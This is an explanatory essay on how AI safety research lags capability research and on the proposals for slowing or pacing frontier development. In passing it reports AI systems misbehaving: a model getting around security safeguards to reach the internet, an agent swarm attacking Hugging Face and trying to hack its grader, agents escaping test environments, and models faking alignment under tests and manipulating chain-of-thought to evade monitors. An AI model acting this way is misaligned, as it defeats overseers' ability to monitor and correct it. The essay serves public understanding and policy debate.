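# What different camps conclude from the lag of AI safety research behind AI capabilities

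## What it means to say that safety research lags

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. Many safety researchers believe that it lags behind the research that makes AI systems more capable, and a good number of officials and heads of AI companies agree. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, made this point in its four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published on 30 November. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

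They were much less sure where this leads. Burnham, who wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on keeping AI under human control, read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The institute believes, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the directors drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, and they conceded that many of the figures are the developers' own internal estimates. They do not know when progress will speed up, or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could hold it back, as could present models' inability to interpret ambiguous results unaided. The remark about evidence means that nobody can show today's techniques will work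 on much stronger systems, not that anyone has shown they will fail.

### The terms

An AI system's capabilities are the tasks it can do, such as writing software, finding security flaws or planning experiments, regardless of how people use it. Capability research is work to extend them. Most of the worry about the lag concerns frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, and their successors.

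Safety research is a looser category. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) places much of it under risk assessment, which includes audits, benchmarks, forecasts of social effects, and tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or might escape control. A separate chapter covers building trustworthy systems, starting with how to specify what a system is for. The field also includes monitoring models in use and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Safety research overlaps with capability research. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so any count of safety researchers depends on what the person counting includes as safety research.

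Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. As the AI policy publication Transformer stresses in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, alignment concerns a system's motives and has little to do with its skill or virtue. An aligned system might be too stupid to do what its user wants, or it might run an excellent phishing campaign for a criminal user.

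Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Good alignment would make this less likely, but a developer who has failed to align a model may still contain it by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can access. Conversely, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued on 30 November 2026 that even a system designed to act on human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. A system well beyond human ability is usually called a superintelligence.

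### Four senses of the lag

People who say that safety research lags may mean that it lags in resources, knowledge, speed or readiness. The evidence for each claim differs in kind and quality.

The lag is plainest in resources. Safety research gets fewer people, less money and less computing power than capability research. According to an estimate in Transformer, about 100 researchers worldwide were thinking full time about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first model in the line that led to ChatGPT. By 2025 there were roughly 600, growth of a little under 30 per cent a year. The estimate is rough and leaves out people who work on everyday faults such as biased or offensive answers. Even several times as many people would be a small part of AI research, most of which goes into making the technology faster, smarter and cheaper. In July 2025 Geoffrey Irving,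 chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, called alignment one of the most "under‑resourced challenges of our time", according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Government spending is also uneven. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

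A lag in knowledge means that researchers know less than they need to about existing models. This is a claim about the present, and someone could hold it without any view on superintelligence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and thinks even that word is generous. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard sets of test situations. But a good score is evidence of good motives only if the model would behave the same way outside the test, and it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on such tests.

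Alek Westover (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is an argument, open to outside auditors, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover thinks nobody knows how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports a similar statement by the AI Security Institute, which wrote in its letter that no known method fully ensures that models always act as their developers intend. Few technologies come with a full guarantee, but lower standards have also proved hard to meet. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's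 *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

The lag in speed means that safety knowledge grows more slowly than capability. The figures for capability are fairly good. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in the research itself. Both findings appear in a letter to a parliamentary committee from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), who accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The AI Security Institute separately tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. This length had been doubling every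 eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That change raises the yearly growth in task length from a factor of about 2.8 to more than 5.

That fivefold growth in task length can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent growth in safety researchers, because task length is an output and researchers are an input. A proper comparison would track the growth of safety knowledge, which has no accepted unit of measurement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that frontier models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks", which compares a measured quantity with one that people can only judge. The judgement may well be right. For at least one safety method, monitoring, OpenAI has found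 that the work gets harder as its models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The lag in readiness is a forecast that somebody will build a dangerously capable AI system before people know how to keep it under control. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, made this forecast cautiously in September 2026, writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is "not clearly on track to". In the same post, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. A panel of independent experts that assessed the leading companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, concluded in December 2025 that none had a robust strategy for controlling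 superintelligent systems, as Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale* reports.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls the point at which AI agents can do research and engineering well on their own a "natural deadline" for having safety measures ready. After that point, recursive self-improvement becomes possible, with AI systems building more capable successors that do the same in turn. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that estimates progress would then become two to twenty times faster. At those rates, ten years of progress would take between six months and five years. Safety researchers who had counted on ten years would have to finish in that shorter time, unless their own work sped up as much.

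Such automation has begun but is partial. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI work equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days. These figures come from the developers themselves, as reported in Inc. Russia's account of the institute's letter. Anthropic has not recorded a case in which AI developed a new model entirely on its own, but De Zoete and Burnikell's worry does not depend on one. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and an undetected error can shape the next generation of models.

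To show how these claims fit together, we can use *K* for what researchers know about making AI safe and *R* for what they would need to know to handle the most capable model at the time. *R* rises as models improve.

- Lag in knowledge: *K* is smaller than *R* today.
- Lag in speed: *K* rises more slowly than *R*.
- Lag in readiness: *K* will be smaller than *R* on the day when someone first builds a dangerously capable model.

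If *K* is below *R* now and rises more slowly until that day, it will still be below *R* when the day comes. A lag in knowledge and a lag in speed together therefore imply a lag in readiness. This holds only if *K* doesn't close the gap before then, and most proposals for dealing with the lag try to change that by slowing the rise of *R* or speeding up the rise of *K*.

The notation does not include resources. People, money and computing power help to raise *K*, but nobody knows how quickly they turn into knowledge, so safety researchers can be badly outnumbered and still be ready in time. Suppose that 600 safety researchers need six years to learn how to control a dangerously capable system, and that the system is eight years away. The safety researchers finish two years early, even though capability researchers outnumber them throughout. Now suppose that governments raise safety research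 to full parity with capability research, but the work still takes six years because each experiment has to wait for the one before, and the dangerous system arrives in three. Safety research then lags by three years in readiness, although it no longer lags in resources.

Some researchers have a plan by which a small field could be enough. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes to solve what he calls a "much easier" problem, which is to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. The model would then work on the harder problem. If he is right, the size of the human field matters much less than whether it solves the easier problem.

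Some people dispute that safety research lags. Their best argument is that measurable safeguards have improved as models have grown more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracked how long its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to break its safety rules across the board. Over several generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Leike has also stated that frontier models become more aligned with every iteration. This progress is evidence against the claim that safety research achieves nothing, but it is weaker evidence against a lag in readiness. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, and resistance to jailbreaks shows how well a model holds out against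 a hostile user, which reveals little about what it would do of its own accord. Leike himself concedes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because present models are not really superhuman. The institute also reported in 2025 that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but by November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

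### From the lag to a conclusion

Even if safety research lags in all four senses, that alone does not determine what anyone should do. On 30 November 2026, several people who accept that capability could outrun control drew different conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he proposed laws to that end, and called a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports both positions. Altman and Brockman wanted industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with room to raise the limits as safeguards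 improve.

Amodei wrote that he rejected a pause because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes it can be built safely. None of these reasons concerns the size of the lag, so Casar could agree with him on every figure about the pace of capabilities and still dispute each reason.

Recommending a response to the lag requires both a value judgment and a belief about what a given action would bring about. The value judgment is roughly that catastrophe is worth a lot of trouble to avoid, and people mostly disagree about how much trouble. The camps differ most in their beliefs about what actions would bring about. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) helps sort these beliefs by distinguishing three abilities: safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely;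 risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is; and capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Someone who expects a lot from safety progress and little from restraint will want to fund research, while someone with the opposite expectations will want to slow down. The table sets out five conclusions that people draw from the lag, with the further premises that each one needs.

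| Conclusion | Added premises |
|---|---|
| Slow or stop development | Extra time yields safety. Governments or companies can slow development, and can get their rivals to slow down too. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed. |
| Spend more on safety research | Money yields safety, which means that capable people and promising ideas are waiting for it. The results arrive in time, and developers use them. |
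| Have AI do the safety research | AI labour yields safety. AI systems become good enough at the work before they become too dangerous to use for it. People can check what they produce. |
| Careful developers should keep building | Others would build the same systems anyway, and less carefully. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer, by its research or its influence, by more than it adds to the race. |
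| Control is hopeless and concern pointless | Effort does not change the outcome. Concern is worthwhile only if it can change the outcome. |

Several of these are compatible. A government could slow development and use the time gained for safety research, some of it done by AI. This plan would rely on the premises of all three rows, though perhaps in a weaker form, since no single measure would have to close the gap alone. Amodei combines the first and fourth rows. He wants the whole industry to slow down and his own company to stay at the front of it. These aims are consistent as long as development can be slowed somewhat but not stopped, and much of his disagreement with Casar is about whether that is the case.

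The view in the last row, that concern is pointless, conflicts with all the others, which depend on people's actions affecting the outcome. It also requires believing that more safety work would not improve the odds at all. Someone can think that safety will probably not be ready in time and still believe that more work would help.

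## The case for slowing or stopping development

People who want to slow or stop AI development disagree about how far to go and for how long, but they share a short argument:

1. Before developers build AI at a new level of capability, somebody has to work out how to keep it safe.
2. That work takes time.
3. If there hasn't been enough time, the next level should wait.

Aircraft became safe partly because engineers studied the ones that crashed. Developers can't learn that way from an AI system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, so the safety work has to come first.

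The second step holds even if AI will soon do the research itself. Carlsmith expects a lot from automated alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that AI systems would still need time to do it.

Most opponents reject the third step. Carlsmith complains that many of them never address the logic directly. If someone accepts that only restraint would save humanity in some realistic scenarios but still opposes it, they have in effect decided that everyone dies in those scenarios. An opponent could fairly reply that restraint might fail or make matters worse, and Carlsmith agrees that these are the hard questions.

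The argument includes no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent can both accept all three steps, though they will disagree about how much delay is justified. They may also disagree about what should happen while the safety work is unfinished. Advocates of a halt think frontier capability should stop rising until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, while advocates of pacing would let it rise at a limited rate, with outsiders checking.

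### Proposals for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, worked on technical alignment for years before turning towards policy in 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI staff members Barnett and Scher (2025), argues that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humans will by default lose control of it and will probably go extinct. It proposes an "Off Switch" and then a "Halt".

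The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that countries would need to monitor frontier AI development and, if necessary, enforce limits on it. The Halt would use this machinery to impose a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field had justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think gaining that confidence could take decades of research.

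They separate the ability to stop from the Halt itself because the political will for a Halt does not exist yet. A government that doubts the danger of misaligned AI might still want the ability to stop, for instance to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Much of the design is still undecided, and their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how governments could use controls on specialised chips to sustain a long moratorium and which computers they would have to monitor once it began.

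Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other scenarios. In one, a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and then takes control of its development worldwide. To end well, the project would have to keep its lead, avoid war with rivals, avoid building a misaligned system in its haste, and prevent its leaders from seizing power. Barnett and Scher consider some of these tasks so difficult that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous.

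Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies compete with little government interference. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, since governments will step in as AI gains military and economic importance. While it lasts, companies will probably release very capable models openly, and anyone could then use them. Some people hope to offset the danger by investing heavily in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

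In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back each other's AI development by threatening to sabotage it. Projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but not so secure that rival states can't monitor them and interfere. Such monitoring and interference are feasible today because large training runs use many thousands of chips, but training methods could change. Barnett and Scher treat this scenario more tentatively than the other two and want more analysis of it.

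They rate the four scenarios on four dangers. One is "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

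The ratings are judgements, and the top row seems to describe a Halt that countries achieve and keep to. Barnett and Scher list drawbacks of a Halt, including that it is hard to achieve, slows the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. A reader who thinks the Halt would probably collapse halfway has reason to give it worse ratings.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It is a sequel to the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, which predicted dire outcomes from a race to build superintelligence. Readers of *AI 2027* included the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look*.

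The plan centres on a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, told Axios that the companies should disclose everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

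Plan A would therefore stop the race without abandoning its goal. Some readers think this is too little. One commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that controls on giant data centres would not save anyone if researchers kept publishing ideas until somebody found an algorithm that didn't need one. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge and, ideally, the closure of the leading companies. Someone defending the plan replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but did not rule out tougher measures if there were the political will for them.

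Another reader preferred Plan S, an alternative in the scenario that aims to gain more than 25 years, and suggested using that time to raise human intelligence. One author replied that a large rise across the whole population would take at least about 40 years, even if everything went quickly. He also conceded that Plan S was a serious proposal, and Plan A's defenders allowed that it might even be better.

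### Proposals for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development.

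*Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. This modest request drew signatures from people leading AI development, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. It also let people with different hopes sign the same text. In comments published with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a milder reason for the statement, saying it would establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

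By September, Amodei had gone further and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack. They sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

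He proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

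Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Companies could use the time to work on alignment, interpretability and testing, and to run their own operations better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

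Barnett and Scher talk about a delay of decades, while Amodei talks about a year or two, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. If the remaining work is mostly careful testing and repair of existing methods, a short delay would help a great deal. If researchers lack a basic understanding of the systems they are building, they might make little progress in two years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. Alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he now wants both general rules for pacing the frontier and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

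Pachocki argues that companies should hold back scaling, which means training larger or more capable models with more computing power, when they cannot show that their systems are safe and under human control. In "An Alien Mind", an essay of 6 September 2026, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

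OpenAI's staff look for warning signs in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he worries that this monitoring is becoming less informative. OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer models are better at manipulating this text and can do more without writing anything out. But he does not want to stop development altogether. TechRepublic notes his argument that faster development could also produce defences for critical infrastructure against AI attacks, and TechRadar's *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* adds that he favours combining better monitoring with coordinated slowing.

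OpenAI already applies a version of this condition. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said in posts that the company now writes a safety case before certain training runs that it expects to make a model considerably more capable. He also insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

A condition like Pachocki's could slow development or stop it, depending on how hard it is to meet. If companies can meet it with some months of extra work, development slows. If Westover is right that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, an honest judge would have to refuse every application, and the condition would have the same effect as MIRI's Halt. A company that judges its own case has a reason to be lenient, which is why Pachocki and Amodei both want outsiders involved.

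### Four ways to slow down

About a week after the employees' letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the US government could pace American AI companies. The proposals are tentative and took less than a week to develop, but they show what a regulator would have to measure.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models, for outside customers. Training a new model requires the same chips, so a company could not train one while every chip was either serving customers or idle. The rule would not stop companies from stocking up on training data in advance, or human engineers from making inference more efficient. The AI Futures Project regards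 the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

A milder rule would set minimum shares of computing power for different uses. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. They would keep most of their revenue. A regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which proponents consider too difficult in practice. They would instead require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to improve capabilities would bear the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit.

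Publication might also make the safety research less relevant to companies' real systems, because they would keep their best code out of experiments whose details they had to disclose. The proposal is therefore to start with a share of around 5 per cent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25 per cent once the arrangement works. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data, because a friendly customer could otherwise do their capability work for them.

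The authors admit that a fixed share has another weakness. In their model, it gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. They would rather gain that time later, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment.

An alternative rule would have more of its effect at that later stage. Companies could use a model in their own research only after a set time had passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. The public would probably get each model before its makers could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. It would slow development most if AI rapidly accelerated AI research, and hardly at all if it did not, so sceptics of recursive self-improvement would have little reason to object. But auditors would have to decide which uses of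 a model count as AI research, and companies could exploit any exception for safety work.

The fourth and most ambitious proposal is to cap risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, over a set future period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. Unlike the other rules, this would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that had tried to align its successor to itself.

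To illustrate the ceiling, the authors suppose that at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost every intellectual task would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that regulation could cut that risk to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that comes to an average of roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

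A monthly ceiling of 1 per cent per company fits a total risk of about 40 per cent if the transition still takes 18 months. Three companies then make 54 company-months, and if each carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of getting through them all is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58 per cent. But pacing is supposed to lengthen the transition. Over three years at the same ceiling, the total risk would reach 66 per cent, not far below the 75 per cent of an unrestrained race. To hold the total at 40 per cent, the average monthly risk per company would have to fall to slightly under half a per cent. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total only if somebody lowers it as the transition gets longer.

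Even a 1 per cent risk is enormous by the standards of other industries, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The risk estimates would also be matters of opinion, and companies would press the assessors to find less risk. A government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule about shares of computing power. The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of the four options. It suggests starting with one of the simpler rules, either the compute shares or the older-model rule, while regulators gain experience.

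The authors are sure that strict pacing should begin once AI can roughly replace human software engineers. Their median estimates for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin today. Some think it is clearly worthwhile, while others expect little benefit, partly because they think AI will take longer to reach that point. All of them favour trying out moderate measures now, especially a safety share of 5 to 20 per cent.

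The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would tie the start to a stated threshold. Its researchers examined the employees' letter and found real support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but they were less certain of the consequences. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that progress has sped up with its latest models, whereas independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

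IFP proposes a conditional rule. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power from those activities into spreading existing AI or into research that made further automation safer, including work on society's defences. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today, but the rule would aim to prevent daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model.

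This should appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI research will never accelerate dangerously can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply. IFP also wants any early measures to do little harm if the danger proves unreal, to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and to avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. It fears that without such preparation a frightened public will demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

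But IFP leaves others to set the threshold, and the idea depends on where they set it. If the threshold is too high, the rule takes effect only after the dangerous systems exist. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

### Whether pacing is enough

In his September 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher welcomed the new proposals but argued that pacing would not adequately limit the long-term risk. Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique* identifies him as Daniel Selsam, who has worked on training models at the company for about five years.

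Selsam argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers can no longer observe how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Researchers can build traps that seem to offer a model freedom or power, but the model will recognise them and behave well. He predicts that scores on alignment tests will rise, as scores on every other benchmark have, and that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not."

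Selsam believes the evidence so far is worrying. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they sometimes do extreme things to achieve them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A model able to overpower humanity would have many more ways to pursue such goals. Selsam suspects that once models are stronger than today's, their good behaviour may no longer count as evidence against this danger. He also fears that models will soon give biased advice about alignment, which would undermine the hope that better AI will solve the problem.

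If Selsam is right, slowing development would not be enough, because giving researchers more time to run safety tests would not make the tests more trustworthy. Pachocki would make scaling depend on a demonstration of safety, and the risk ceiling depends on assessors' estimates. Both proposals would let development continue based on evidence that Selsam expects to become worthless.

The same point complicates a halt. Barnett and Scher would lift the one they propose when the field has justified confidence, which would have to come from something better than watching models behave. Interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, might provide that confidence, and Amodei lists it among the uses for the extra time. Selsam's argument is strongest against plans that rely on behavioural tests alone. According to Clubic, he admits that he has no ready solution.

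Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) presents a November statement by a different group, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and several Nobel laureates. The signatories want to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject what they call its "reckless bid for technological dominance".

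Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while advertising it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute cites the company's statement in its stock-market filing that Claude writes over 90 per cent of its own code, and Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to drop promises to pause unsafe development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and campaign for laws that make its competitors stop too.

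Aguirre and Amodei disagree less about the law than the tone suggests, since both want binding rules against full recursive self-improvement. They disagree more about what a company should do before such rules exist. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop first. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence the others to adopt better practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The institute's charge of hypocrisy, if true, is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic will restrain itself. It does not show that pacing is the wrong policy, and it arguably strengthens the case for outside enforcement.

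### The option to slow, and the harm in using it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes being able to slow AI development from choosing to slow it. He thinks safe development needs three abilities: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Restraint matters most when risk evaluation shows that the next step is too dangerous or when safety progress stalls, because a society that cannot slow down will take the next step anyway. Carlsmith therefore finds the case for building the ability to slow down quite strong, even for people who do not want to use it today.

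A single developer can already "burn a lead" by using its head start over competitors to work on safety, or drop out of the race and concentrate on research that helps everyone. Burning a lead gains only as much time as the developer is ahead, and dropping out doesn't stop its competitors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, because governments exist partly to solve this kind of problem. He thinks it is reasonable to demand at least as detailed a safety case from a company that might kill everyone as from one that runs a nuclear power station.

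There is no government to do this between countries. Carlsmith uses an example to dispute the common assumption that each country must race whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the two countries also end up with a world order somewhere between the ones that each would have imposed.

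Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your own country is worth 1, and a world led by the rival is worth *v*, which is at most 1. Suppose also that the shared world is worth (1 + *v*)/2, halfway between the values of the two countries' worlds.

- If the rival rushes, rushing and winning gives you 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Holding back gives 0.4 × *v*, which is at most 0.4. You should rush.
- If the rival holds back, rushing still gives 0.5. Holding back gives 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11. You should then hold back too.

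Each country does best by matching what the other does, as long as it values a world led by its rival more than about a ninth as much as a world led by itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Cooperation is easier to reach here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Expectations also matter, because a government that publicly says it expects its rival to cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

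A government will rush in any case if it considers the rival's victory hardly better than extinction (a *v* near zero) or does not believe in the danger. President Trump, who rejected calls to slow down, said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why arguments about slowing AI so often turn to China.

Carlsmith's own first worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Holding everyone back requires an authority that can stop them. Its job is fairly simple if it only has to enforce a complete halt, but that would also block the alignment research the halt was meant to buy time for. If the authority lets selected researchers continue and decides when capabilities may advance again, it controls who may work on the most powerful technology in the world. International inspectors might also need access to each country's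 algorithms, which would centralise development further. Carlsmith thinks restraint should probably include both research and a way to resume development, so he cannot avoid this problem by favouring a complete halt.

Other advocates of slowing see the same danger. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of bad lock-in under their own Halt as middling. Plan A would keep several companies and countries in the field and make their research public. Altman, according to Business Today, describes a narrow path between losing control to AI and letting one person, company or country use it to rule everyone else.

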